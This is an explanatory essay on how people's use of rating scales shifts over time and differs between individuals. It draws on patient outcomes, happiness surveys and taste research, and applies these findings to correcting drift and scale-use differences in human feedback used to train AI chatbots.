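Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, used the then-test with 171 people who had surgery to rebuild a knee ligament. Patients filled in two knee questionnaires before the operation and again one and two years later. At each follow-up they also filled them in as they remembered their knee before surgery. These are three of the average scores at one year, on scales where 100 is best:

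| | Given before surgery | "Before" score given a year later | After surgery | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 68.9 | 60.7 | 87.6 | 8.2 |
| Stiffness, swelling and similar symptoms | 64.4 | 49.2 | 79.3 | 15.3 |
| Sport | 40.7 | 38.5 | 74.7 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only patients who came back, so it can differ slightly from the result of subtraction. Pain improved by 18.7 points by the usual calculation and by 26.9 points by the then-test, which is 44% more. Recalibration ranged from 3 to 18 points across all the scores and both follow-ups. Only the sport score at one year showed no statistically significant shift.

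The average difference for sport was small, but individual patients varied widely. About 32% remembered their sporting ability as at least 10 points worse than they had reported, and 27% remembered it as at least 10 points better. Marmura and colleagues count any difference this large as meaningful recalibration. But imprecise memory would also scatter answers in both directions, so we can't tell from these percentages how many patients had changed their standards.

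Other studies usually find smaller shifts than the knee patients' shift in pain, which was nearly half the standard deviation of their scores before surgery. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* and found that typical recalibration effects were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. Changes in priorities or concepts were rarely above 0.15.

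The review found response shift in 16.3% of the 4,868 possible effects its studies tested, about three times what chance alone would produce if each test had a 5% false-alarm rate. It also found at least one effect in 87% of the studies, but that figure is less informative because the studies tested an average of 32 effects each. A study running 32 independent tests at that false-alarm rate would find at least one effect by chance about 80% of the time.

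### Whether the then-test measures faulty memory

The then-test works only if patients remember their earlier condition correctly. Vanier and colleagues describe a rival theory, in which people infer their past condition from how they feel now and how much they believe they should have changed, rather than recalling it. Under this theory, a patient who expects surgery to help would remember their knee as worse than it was, and the then-test would show recalibration even if the patient's standards had never changed. It could also explain why people who take a course to become less dogmatic decide that they used to be very dogmatic.

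Marmura and colleagues accept that memory error probably contributes to their figures, but doubt it is the main cause. In an earlier study, their team showed patients their original scores beside the remembered ones. Patients explained the gaps by describing new experiences and comparisons rather than saying they had forgotten. This is only modest support for the team's view, because people can sincerely explain a discrepancy without knowing what caused it.

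Some methods don't rely on patients' memory. One, developed by Oort, checks whether answers that usually change together no longer do. Suppose a questionnaire asks about pain, tiredness and mood, which usually follow a patient's overall health. If tiredness scores improve after treatment by more than the other answers would predict, patients may have recalibrated what they call tired. If tiredness becomes less closely tied to overall health, their priorities may have changed. A Rasch analysis can similarly check whether the thresholds between answers have moved. These tests also work on records that hospitals already hold. One project in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of a society for quality of life research applied such a test to 3,389 Canadians who had a knee replacement.

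However, these statistical tests need several questions, so they can't be used on a single 0 to 10 rating. They also need the patient's standards to stay the same on some of those questions. If a patient becomes more tolerant of pain, tiredness and low mood all at once, the tests will wrongly show that the patient's health has improved. Another option is to have patients rate the same written description of a health problem at each visit. This doesn't rely on memory or require several questions, although people may not rate a description the way they rate themselves.

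For trials, Marmura and colleagues suggest comparing the treatment groups' scores at follow-up, adjusted for differences at the start, instead of measuring how much each patient's score has changed. The comparison is still fair if patients in both groups change their standards in the same way. But Marmura and colleagues think the better treatment may also raise patients' standards more, which would make the comparison less fair.

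### Do people keep the same happiness scale for decades?

At any one time, richer people report being happier than poorer people. Yet in many countries, average life satisfaction has barely moved over decades of economic growth. This is the Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin, who explained it by adaptation. People want more as they get more, so they don't end up any happier. But recalibration would produce the same flat line. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) write the two explanations roughly as follows, where h is how satisfied a person feels and f is the reporting function:

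```
adaptation:     rating = f( h(circumstances, aspirations) )
recalibration:  rating = f( h(circumstances), aspirations )
```

With adaptation, rising aspirations reduce people's satisfaction. With recalibration, people feel more satisfied, but they need more satisfaction to give the same number. If someone's life improves from 60 to 75 and they answer 6 both times, we can't tell from the answers which happened. The difference is important for policy, since adaptation would mean that growth had failed to make people happier, while recalibration would mean that they were happier but their answers didn't show it.

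Prati and Senik use memories to work out what recalibration alone implies. In 1959, Americans put themselves at 6.58 on average on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best (10). In 1964, a new sample put themselves at 6.81 and said they had been at 5.92 five years earlier. Prati and Senik raise the remembered figure by 0.12, to 6.04, to correct for memory. If the bottom of the ladder hasn't moved, a step in 1964 stood for 6.58 / 6.04, or 1.09 times as much satisfaction as a step in 1959. The 1964 average is then about 7.4 on the 1959 ladder. When they repeat this for each five-year period, the 2008 average comes to 17.2 on the 1959 ladder. If instead the whole ladder has moved up without stretching, satisfaction still roughly doubles.

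These results depend heavily on the correction for memory. Americans rated their present lives 0.74 points above their remembered ones on average, so a memory bias of about that size would account for the whole rise. The much smaller bias estimate of 0.12 points comes from a survey in which 1,647 Americans rated their lives and then tried to recall their satisfaction two weeks later. Prati and Senik assume the bias is no larger over five years. In support, they found that 557 people in Britain made the same average error when recalling their income from one year ago and from two years ago. But people can look up their income, and a general belief that life gets better would distort memories from five years ago more than memories from two weeks ago.

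The bias also seems to depend on how people feel now. Prati and Senik's earlier study of more than 60,000 adults in four countries, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, found that happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, while unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had worsened. Prati and Senik attributed the gap between past ratings and memories to faulty memory, but the newer study interprets most of the same kind of gap as a change in how people use the scale.

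The method gives more plausible results than the raw ratings in some crises. Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but the version with a fixed bottom to the ladder shows a fall of almost two points. In France, the raw ratings make 2020 one of the happiest years on record, while the corrected ratings show a decline. These results don't show that the correction is the right size, since people in a war may also remember peacetime as better than it was. Prati and Senik themselves doubt that American happiness more than doubled, and expect that both recalibration and adaptation played a part.

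Over shorter periods, the problem looks more manageable. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2022) used British survey data that follow the same people over time. He found that whatever changes people's satisfaction usually moves their standards in the same direction. Losing a job, for example, makes people less satisfied but also less demanding, so their ratings understate the harm. *You Don't Know What You've Got till It's Gone!* reaches a similar conclusion from the finding that unemployed people raise the score they give to their past. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people used the scale, but Kaiser found that correcting for such shifts rarely changed the sign or statistical significance of a result. Researchers can therefore probably trust the direction of the raw ratings when studying the effect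 of unemployment, but they have much less reason to when comparing national averages 50 years apart.

### Rewarding an agent for improving

AI researchers encountered a version of this problem before they used human feedback to train chatbots. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from -50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). The researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, it either walked straight through the forbidden squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third round, it always took the slow route.

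Trainers rated the same first step of that third round differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. The step got an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, -18.3 if it had taken the slow route all along, and -10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. So trainers seemed to be judging whether the dog had improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity that AI researchers call the advantage:

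```
advantage = value of this action - average value of what the agent does now
```

Suppose the bad, slow and best routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. While the dog almost always takes the bad route, the slow one has an advantage of about +4. Once the dog almost always takes the best route, the slow one has an advantage of about -4, and the best route's advantage is close to 0. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed measure of quality could then score the best route as worthless and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage instead, and used it to teach a robot five behaviours.

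The trainers may not have changed their standards the way a patient does after a kidney stone. They may have praised a clumsy dog for a small improvement on purpose, which is a reasonable way to teach. But the effect on the data is the same, because the number still depends on when the trainer gave it.

### Stricter verdicts on unchanged models

People who rate chatbots often don't know which model they are judging, so they can't reward it for improving, but they can still come to expect more. The best evidence that they do is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of votes on the public website Chatbot Arena. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Many of the models stayed on the site unchanged for months, and the study covers 1.26 million votes cast on pairs of these models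 between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose for all fourteen pairs that got many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A changing mix of visitors can't explain all of this, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which the site uses to identify visitors. Visitors who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so people were probably raising their standards outside the site too.

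Across the whole site, the result looks like the Easterlin paradox. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes were 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Here, though, raters didn't have to rely on memory, because the old models were still available to judge.

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation. The trend was smaller but still clear for easy English prompts, at 1.30 points a month. It also appeared in pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, and in the periods between changes to the website. But the voting records don't include the text of the prompts, so visitors could have started asking for more without the records showing it. Voters may also have kept the same standard while getting better at spotting mistakes. A test with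 planted errors could distinguish this from a change in standards.

The change was slow. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter harsher in the next vote, so the change differs from the short-term effects that neighbouring items have on ratings. The data end in August 2024, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. It is also unclear whether paid raters with written instructions would show it as strongly as volunteers.

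### What comparisons avoid

Voters who chose between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its total change ran from -1.9 to +1.9 points. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The 2023 data are weaker evidence of steadiness, because the stronger model's share fell by up to 9 points early on, when there were few votes.

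Comparisons are steadier because a higher standard applies to both responses, so the better one still wins. Letting raters reject both responses removes this protection. Suppose two responses have qualities of 60 and 50. A rater who accepts anything above 55 will choose the first. If the rater later requires 65, they will answer "both are bad", and the developer no longer learns which was better. Chen and colleagues suggest always asking for a choice and asking separately whether each response is acceptable.

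Changing standards can also affect graded comparisons, because a stretched scale makes differences look smaller. If the quality of the best response a rater can imagine rises from 100 to 125, the gap between responses with qualities of 60 and 75 shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.2 on a 0–10 scale. The rater might then call the second response "slightly better" instead of "better", and training on those labels would teach the reward model a smaller gap.

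Comparisons don't protect against changes in raters' priorities, which can reverse which of two responses they prefer. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) found that human reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, gave less credit over time for complex vocabulary, which had become easy to produce. An unchanged AI grader kept rewarding it. The grader's scores agreed with human scores about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other, so a developer who checked only the level of agreement would have missed the problem. A reward model trained on old comparisons could similarly keep outdated preferences.

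### Testing for drift between rounds

Developers often collect feedback in rounds, with each round covering responses from a newer model. If raters only compare new responses with each other, their choices don't show how much better the new model is than the old one. Absolute ratings can show this only if raters have kept the same standard across rounds.

There is little public evidence on whether raters' standards change over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators labelled two batches of items on different days. One of them called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no trend within either batch. In hidden repeats of 80 items, two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which was too few changes to confirm that this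 annotator had become stricter. The other annotator's rate stayed flat after the first fifth of the items.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows how such drift can mislead a developer. The researchers tuned an AI grader to match people's ratings of research ideas, then used it to choose ideas for a second wave of ratings. The chosen ideas seemed better than the earlier ones. But people had also rated some of the earlier ideas again, and the improvement vanished when the researchers used these repeat ratings to correct for drift. The judges had apparently become more generous, so standards don't always rise. They still valued much the same things in an idea.

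A developer could run the same check by hiding a fixed set of prompts and responses in every round. Suppose these reference items average 6.0 in the first round and 5.2 in the third, while the new model's responses average 6.4 in the third. The reference items dropped by 0.8, so the new responses would have averaged about 7.2 by the first round's standards. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 models with many votes. They estimated the drift for each model from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting that drift cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

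The reference items should range from poor to excellent, because subtracting one number from every rating works only if all the ratings have moved by the same amount. With the stretched scale, a response of quality 60 drops from 6 to 4.8, but one of quality 20 drops only from 2 to 1.6. Keeping some of the same raters in every round would also help, since differences between old and new raters could otherwise be mistaken for a change in standards.

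Whether to correct for drift depends on how the ratings will be used. A developer comparing a new model with last year's needs a fixed standard. But a developer deciding what the next model should do may prefer the newer, stricter ratings if users now expect more from a chatbot.

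## Whether two people's sevens mean the same

Hidden reference items can show that raters have become stricter, because the items stay the same while the ratings change, but there is no fixed item for comparing two people's feelings. The Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, gives the example of Peter and Anna, who use different numbers for the same level of wellbeing. If Peter answers 7 and Anna answers 5, he may be happier, or they may be equally happy and he may prefer higher numbers.

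Asking two people to rate again doesn't show whether their sevens mean the same, since one of them may favour high numbers every time. Economists call this an identification problem, because many combinations of feelings and ways of turning them into numbers would produce the same answers.

Comparing group averages is more reliable than comparing two people's scores, but only if the groups contain a similar mix of scoring habits. French respondents report surprisingly low life satisfaction, and women report higher life satisfaction than men despite doing worse on many objective measures. Each difference could be real, or the groups could be using the scale differently. To find out, researchers need both groups to rate something they experience in the same way.

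### Supertasters and the elastic ruler

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk met this problem while studying taste. Some people find a chemical called PROP intensely bitter, and others taste little or nothing. Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk (2006), in *Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation*, call the first group tasters and the second nontasters. Some tasters are "supertasters", who also get the strongest sensations from chilli and fat.

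Taste scales often use labels such as "very strong". *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* compares these labels to marks on an elastic ruler. People understand that a "very strong" smell of roses is weaker than a "very strong" headache because they stretch the ruler to fit the subject. But they also stretch it to fit their own experience, so a supertaster's "very strong" taste is stronger than a nontaster's.

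Suppose the top label, "very strong taste", means a strength of 20 to nontasters and 30 to supertasters on some common measure, and everyone rates a taste as a share of that:

| | Strength to nontasters | Strength to supertasters | Nontasters' rating out of 10 | Supertasters' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black coffee | 10 | 24 | 5 | 8 |
| Grapefruit | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Milk chocolate | 10 | 12 | 5 | 4 |

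Coffee tastes 2.4 times as strong to the supertasters, but they rate it only 1.6 times as high. For grapefruit, the difference disappears in the ratings. For chocolate, it reverses, and the supertasters give the lower number despite the stronger sensation. Snyder and colleagues describe all three errors and report that they occur with real tastes and foods.

The same thing could happen with pain. Bartoshuk's example, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, is that women who have had children have a higher "worst imaginable pain" than men. If so, a mother would give a lower number than a man in equal pain.

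### Two ways to compare tastes

Bartoshuk's first remedy was magnitude matching, in which people rate the taste and also rate something unrelated to taste, such as a sound. The researcher then rescales each person's taste ratings:

```
adjusted taste rating = taste rating × (everyone's average rating of the sound / own rating of the sound)
```

If two people both rate a drink's taste 40, but the first rates the same sound 40 and the second rates it 20, the average sound rating is 30. Scaling each person's ratings so that their sound rating becomes 30 gives adjusted taste ratings of 30 and 60. The second person seems to have used lower numbers for everything, so their 40 stands for a stronger taste.

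This works only if the sound is equally loud, on average, to the groups being compared. Bartoshuk first used the saltiness of table salt as the standard, assuming that the inability to taste one family of bitter chemicals had nothing to do with salt. When she switched to sounds, she found that salt also tastes stronger to supertasters, so the earlier comparisons had understated the differences between the groups.

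Her second remedy, the general labelled magnitude scale, changes the top label to "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". Supertasters have stronger tastes than other people, but there is no obvious reason why their strongest sensation of any kind should be stronger. The other labels are unevenly spaced, at distances based on earlier experiments. *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends* uses a version with "moderate" at 16 out of 100, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 53.

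The new scale gave about the same differences between groups as magnitude matching. This agreement is limited support, since both methods rely on the assumption that supertasters experience sensations other than taste much as other people do. A better check is to count the small bumps on the tongue that hold taste buds, because supertasters tend to have more of them and researchers can count them without using ratings. Ratings from both of Bartoshuk's methods correlate well with the number of bumps, while ratings from ordinary category scales correlate much less well.

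Even on the general scale, the same rating can mean different things from different people. Snyder and colleagues concede that "imaginable" is a poor standard because people's imaginations differ. They suggest "strongest sensation of any kind ever experienced" instead, but that depends on what each person has experienced. In *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners*, participants used the general scale to rate both the sweetness of drinks and the heaviness of bottles. People who gave high sweetness ratings also tended to give high heaviness ratings (a correlation of 0.47). The researchers took this as a sign that people use the scale differently, and rescaled everyone's sweetness ratings. But if some people feel all sensations more intensely, the rescaling removed a real difference.

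Pain researchers have found signs of the same elasticity. Becker, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) note in *What does "moderate pain" mean?* that the numbers people give their pain often correlate poorly with the words they choose for it, which suggests that the same number stands for different sensations in different people. They studied healthy people and people with recurring or persistent pain, and found subgroups that understood the scale differently and also rated experimental pain differently.

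### Rating an imaginary person

Wellbeing researchers have more often used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates, because people can't match how happy they are to a sound with much confidence. King, Murray and colleagues developed the method in 2004 to compare survey answers between countries.

A pain survey might describe Maria, whose back pain wakes her most nights and stops her from lifting a shopping bag. Anna and Peter both rate their own pain 6, but Anna gives Maria a 4 and Peter gives her an 8. Anna thinks her own pain is worse than Maria's, and Peter thinks his is milder. If they both imagine Maria's pain the same way, Anna is in more pain than Peter, even though they rated their own pain the same.

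The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for Maria's pain as for their own. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands Maria's pain to be at the same level, apart from random error.

The economist Angus Deaton objected in 2011 that people whose lives are very different from Maria's may be unable to imagine hers. Other critics add that some people have more empathy than others, and that people fill in whatever the description leaves out, often from their own lives. Filling in details this way can make the correction harmful. Suppose a cheerful respondent with a supportive family imagines that the person in a vignette has one too, and so rates that person as very happy. The researcher will conclude that the respondent favours high numbers and will lower the respondent's own score, even though the respondent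 really is happier.

Deaton also pointed out a way to test response consistency. If someone's situation matches a vignette exactly, they should give themselves and the imaginary person the same rating.

The Happier Lives Institute reports that vignette studies generally find that people's scales differ, but not by enough to change whether something seems good or bad for wellbeing. It also warns that researchers have rarely checked whether different correction methods agree.

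### Calibration questions

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) developed a correction that does not have to rely on vignettes. They used calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone, so differences in people's answers show differences in how they use the scale. One question showed a grey circle and asked how dark it was, from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). Others asked about the curviness of a line or the size of a region on a map of an invented continent. Unlike a vignette, a circle leaves no details to fill in and gives people no reason to feel sympathy.

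The main survey had 18 calibration questions: nine visual ones like these and nine vignettes, which the researchers included to see how vignettes perform. It also had 33 questions about respondents' own lives, answered on the same scale. In 2022, 5,970 Americans completed it on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the main analysis used 3,358 who passed strict quality checks.

People who gave higher numbers to circles and lines were only slightly more likely to give higher numbers to their own lives (a correlation of 0.12). For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39. Vignettes may better capture people's habits in rating wellbeing, or people may be projecting their own lives into the vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues can't tell which.

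### The shifter and the stretcher

When the researchers plotted one group's average answers to the calibration questions against another's, the points lay close to a straight line. Two numbers are enough to describe a straight line, so they describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The shifter is how high the person rates in general, and the stretcher is how much of the scale the person uses:

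```
rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (true value - 60) + error
```

The "true value" is the average rating respondents would give the same thing. The 60 is rounded from 59.9, a midpoint estimated from the data and chosen so that shifters and stretchers are uncorrelated across people. Someone who rates exactly as the average person does has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1.

The researchers estimate a person's two numbers by fitting a line that predicts the person's answers to the calibration questions from the average answer to each question. The slope of the line is the stretcher, and its height at 60 gives the shifter.

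Here are two people who rate the same two things, ignoring error:

| | Shifter | Stretcher | Rating when true value is 70 | Rating when true value is 50 | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 1 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Peter | 10 | 0.5 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 10 |

Peter rates both things higher than Anna does, but his ratings are closer together. Survey researchers often handle such differences by subtracting each person's mean from their ratings. That leaves Anna with +10 and -10 and Peter with +5 and -5. Their means now match, but the gaps are still 20 and 10, because subtracting the same number from both of a person's ratings doesn't change the distance between them.

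Peter's numbers are not extreme. The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so roughly 95% of people had a shifter within 16 points of the average. For the stretcher, 95% of people fell between 0.4 and 1.6.

If we knew Peter's shifter and stretcher exactly, we could undo them, and his 75 would become (75 - 60 - 10) / 0.5 + 60, or 70. But even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error for one person's stretcher was 0.27. An estimate of 0.25 for Peter instead of 0.5 would turn his 75 into 80 and his 65 into 40. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individual answers, and instead use the calibration questions to correct averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample.

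The correction puts everyone on the average person's scale, but the steps on that scale may be uneven. Two people's answers can have a straight-line relationship even if both people reserve the top of the scale for very large differences.

### How much the differences matter

How a person uses a rating scale on one topic only partly predicts how they use it on another. In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three-fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was common to all the topics, and the rest was specific to each topic. Someone might use high numbers for safety and low ones for the darkness of a circle. A correction based on questions about circles and lines therefore can't remove every difference in how people use the scale to rate their lives.

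The correction had its largest effect on inequality in wellbeing. The variance of life satisfaction fell from 662 to 274, and the variances of happiness, anxiety and the sense that life is worthwhile also fell by more than half. Only about a fifth of the fall came from correcting for differences in how people use the scale, and the rest came from removing random error in the answers. Scale use therefore accounted for roughly 12% of the original variance in life satisfaction. The error figure is uncertain, because the researchers assumed that people make as much random error when rating their own lives as when answering the calibration questions.

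The main kind of random error in a single answer had a standard deviation of about 16 points, twice that of the shifter, so random error is the bigger problem when comparing two individuals.

The correction barely changed what predicted life satisfaction, but it did change what predicted anxiety. Before the correction, married people scored 4.7 points better than similar unmarried people on a question about not feeling anxious, and afterward the gap was 3.1 points. The gap in life satisfaction fell only from 9.7 to 8.9 points. Demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, near the average for the anxiety question.

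When 2,472 of the respondents answered the same 18 calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variance in the stretcher (how widely a person spreads their answers) had persisted, compared with 55% for the shifter (how high they rate overall). Subtracting a person's long-run mean therefore leaves the stretcher and much of the shifter uncorrected.

As a test of the whole method, respondents rated their own height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. An increase of one standard deviation in actual height went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in the uncorrected ratings and 0.85 in the corrected ones. For weight, the correction raised the figure from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the correction removes random error, which reduces the ratings' standard deviation.

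In *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, Kaiser (2025) calls the method a major innovation but wants more diverse and reliable samples. His concern is reasonable, because the researchers discarded over two-fifths of the people who finished the survey. The slider also started at 50 for every question, which could have pulled some people's answers towards the middle and made them look like people who use a narrow range of the scale.

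### The case that scales are roughly comparable

*The Comparability of Subjective Scales* (Plant, 2020) offers a philosophical defence of wellbeing scales. Plant argues that respondents want researchers to understand them, but nobody has told them what the numbers mean. They are like two friends who have to meet in a city without having agreed where, and who both go to the most obvious place. Plant thinks the obvious reading of a happiness scale is that 10 is the most happiness anyone really feels, 0 is the least, and the steps in between are equal. If everyone independently settles on this reading, their answers will be comparable.

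He sets out four conditions that together are enough for numbers to be comparable on average:

- The feeling itself comes in amounts, so that one difference in happiness can be twice another.
- Each step on the scale stands for the same change in the feeling.
- Each person uses the scale in the same way over time.
- Different people use the scale in the same way.

The last two conditions also require the ends of the scale to stand for the real limits of the feeling. Plant compares the scale to a measuring stick. The first condition is that such a stick is possible at all, the second that it is straight, the third that its length stays the same, and the fourth that everyone's stick is the same length. If the first fails, nothing can be done. The others can fail slightly without much harm, as a slightly bent stick is still useful. Plant finds some evidence for each condition and no strong evidence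 against any, and tentatively concludes that we can take the numbers roughly at face value.

The ends of the scale are the weak point. Two people can agree that 10 means the most happiness anyone feels and still have very different ideas of how much that is, because neither has felt anyone else's happiness. A supertaster and a nontaster could both follow Plant's rule and still misunderstand each other. The back pain patients had not settled on an obvious meaning of 10 either, since their examples included both being burned alive and hitting a shin on a bar.

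Plant's conclusion holds up better for averages than for individuals. If two people both have a true value of 60, their shifters will typically differ by about 11 points. For the averages of two groups of 1,000 people with the same mix of habits, the typical difference is about 0.4 points. Groups seem to have fairly similar mixes. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher. The anxiety result shows that even small differences between groups can matter when the measured effect is also small.

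### Do AI raters differ in the same way?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is relevant here because it records who gave each score. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from many countries, who talked to language models about topics they chose and scored the responses. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted to record differences of opinion.

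This design has the same identification problem as a happiness survey. If one rater's scores average 80 and another's average 60, the first may favour high numbers, have asked easier questions, have received better answers or have liked the same sort of answer more. PRISM's scores alone can't separate these explanations, because the two raters mostly judged different text.

Raters who score the same items provide better evidence. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment where people rated machine translations on a 5-point scale. Converting each person's ratings to a common scale markedly improved agreement between raters, so people seemed to favour different parts of the original scale. But agreement was still only 0.28, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of the disagreement must have come from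 something else, such as careless answers or real differences of judgment.

When one rater compares two responses, their tendency to score everything higher or lower (the shifter) cancels out. Their tendency to spread scores more widely or narrowly (the stretcher) remains if the developer uses the size of the preference. For the same pair of responses, Anna might answer "better" and Peter "slightly better" even if they see the same difference in quality.

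### What standardizing removes

The translation researchers used z-scores, the usual way to put raters on a common footing:

```
z-score = (rating - rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation
```

Subtracting each person's mean from their ratings still leaves Anna's 70 and 50 more spread out than Peter's 75 and 65. Dividing the results by each person's standard deviation removes this difference, so both people's ratings become +1 and -1.

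Standardizing works for Anna and Peter because they rated the same two things. Suppose instead that two raters both have a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1, so their raw ratings are accurate, but the first sees responses worth 90, 80 and 70 while the second sees responses worth 50, 40 and 30. Both sets of ratings become +1.2, 0 and -1.2. A reward model trained on these z-scores would learn to score a response worth 50 much higher than one worth 70. Benjamin and colleagues reject standardizing wellbeing ratings for this reason, since a person who gives low ratings to everything in their life may have a bad life.

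Z-scores are therefore safest when every rater sees a similar mix of responses. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, compared answers from AI systems and people to find which source gave the best ones. Each rater scored three AI answers and two human answers to a question, so generous raters couldn't favour one source by seeing more of it. *QoNext* (2025), a study of how users experience AI responses, gave raters 54 randomly arranged question-answer pairs per session and standardized all 15,768 ratings. Applying the same formula to PRISM would be riskier because its raters chose their own topics.

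Even when raters score the same mix of responses, the formula removes every difference in their averages as if it were a habit. A doctor who gives low scores to most medical answers may have noticed errors that other raters missed, but standardizing gives the doctor the same average as everyone else. Random error also increases a rater's standard deviation, which shrinks the gaps between their z-scores. If Anna's ratings had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap between her two z-scores would shrink from 2 to about 1.4. Careless raters would therefore count for less, which may be useful but doesn't correct for differences in how people use the scale.

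The right correction also depends on how the scale works. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examines evaluations in which raters mark the errors in a translation and each error adds to its score. Harsh raters give larger scores, so they have more influence on the average. One option is to multiply each rater's scores by a constant specific to that rater so that all raters have the same mean, which treats harshness as a scaling factor.

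### Different ideas of "helpful"

QoNext computed z-scores, then removed raters whose rankings correlated below 0.5 with the group average. Some of these raters were probably careless, but others may have used the scale normally and valued different things.

Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks a chatbot for help. One response lists the benefits they can claim, and the other is mostly sympathy. Three raters score both for helpfulness:

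| Rater | List of benefits | Sympathy | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes "helpful" to mean informative | 80 | 40 | +1, -1 |
| Means the same, but uses less of the scale | 70 | 50 | +1, -1 |
| Takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive | 40 | 80 | -1, +1 |

Standardizing brings the first two raters into agreement and leaves the third exactly opposed to them. Shifting the first rater's scores or stretching them by a positive factor can't turn them into the third's, because the order is different. Benjamin and colleagues' method assumes that everyone would put the same states in the same order. They admit that this may fail for life satisfaction, since people care about different parts of life. It may also fail for "helpful", which is at least as broad.

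In principle, a developer can tell differences in scale use from differences in criteria by having raters score the same varied set of responses several times. If one rater's average scores for the responses rise steadily with another's, the two raters differ mainly in how they use the scale. If they repeatedly put the responses in a different order, they have different criteria.

The responses in the set have to differ in the qualities raters care about. For example, one rater might judge helpfulness half on information and half on sympathy. If the responses differ only in how informative they are, this rater's scores will move half as much as those of someone who cares only about information, which looks the same as a stretcher of 0.5. The set would need responses that also differ in sympathy to show that this rater is using a different criterion.

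Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers may need to build models that behave differently for raters who want different things, but should ask a better question when raters merely understand a word differently.

### Calibration questions for AI raters

Public datasets of AI feedback do not seem to include calibration questions in Benjamin and colleagues' sense. Developers could easily add them, but would have to choose them carefully.

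Grey circles would be easy to use, and nobody has a personal stake in how dark they are. But they capture only the rating habits that carry over from circles to chatbot responses, and in the wellbeing survey the habits people showed with circles were only weakly related to how they rated their lives. A developer could instead have everyone rate the same ordinary chatbot response, which is closer to the real task. But raters may genuinely disagree about how good the response is, and then the developer would be correcting their opinions.

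Narrow questions about responses are probably a better compromise. For example, a prompt could ask for ten facts, and raters could judge the completeness of answers that supply three, five or eight of them. People could still disagree about which facts matter most, so the facts should be of similar importance. The answers should also avoid the extremes, because a rater who has given the highest possible score can't show how much higher they would have gone.

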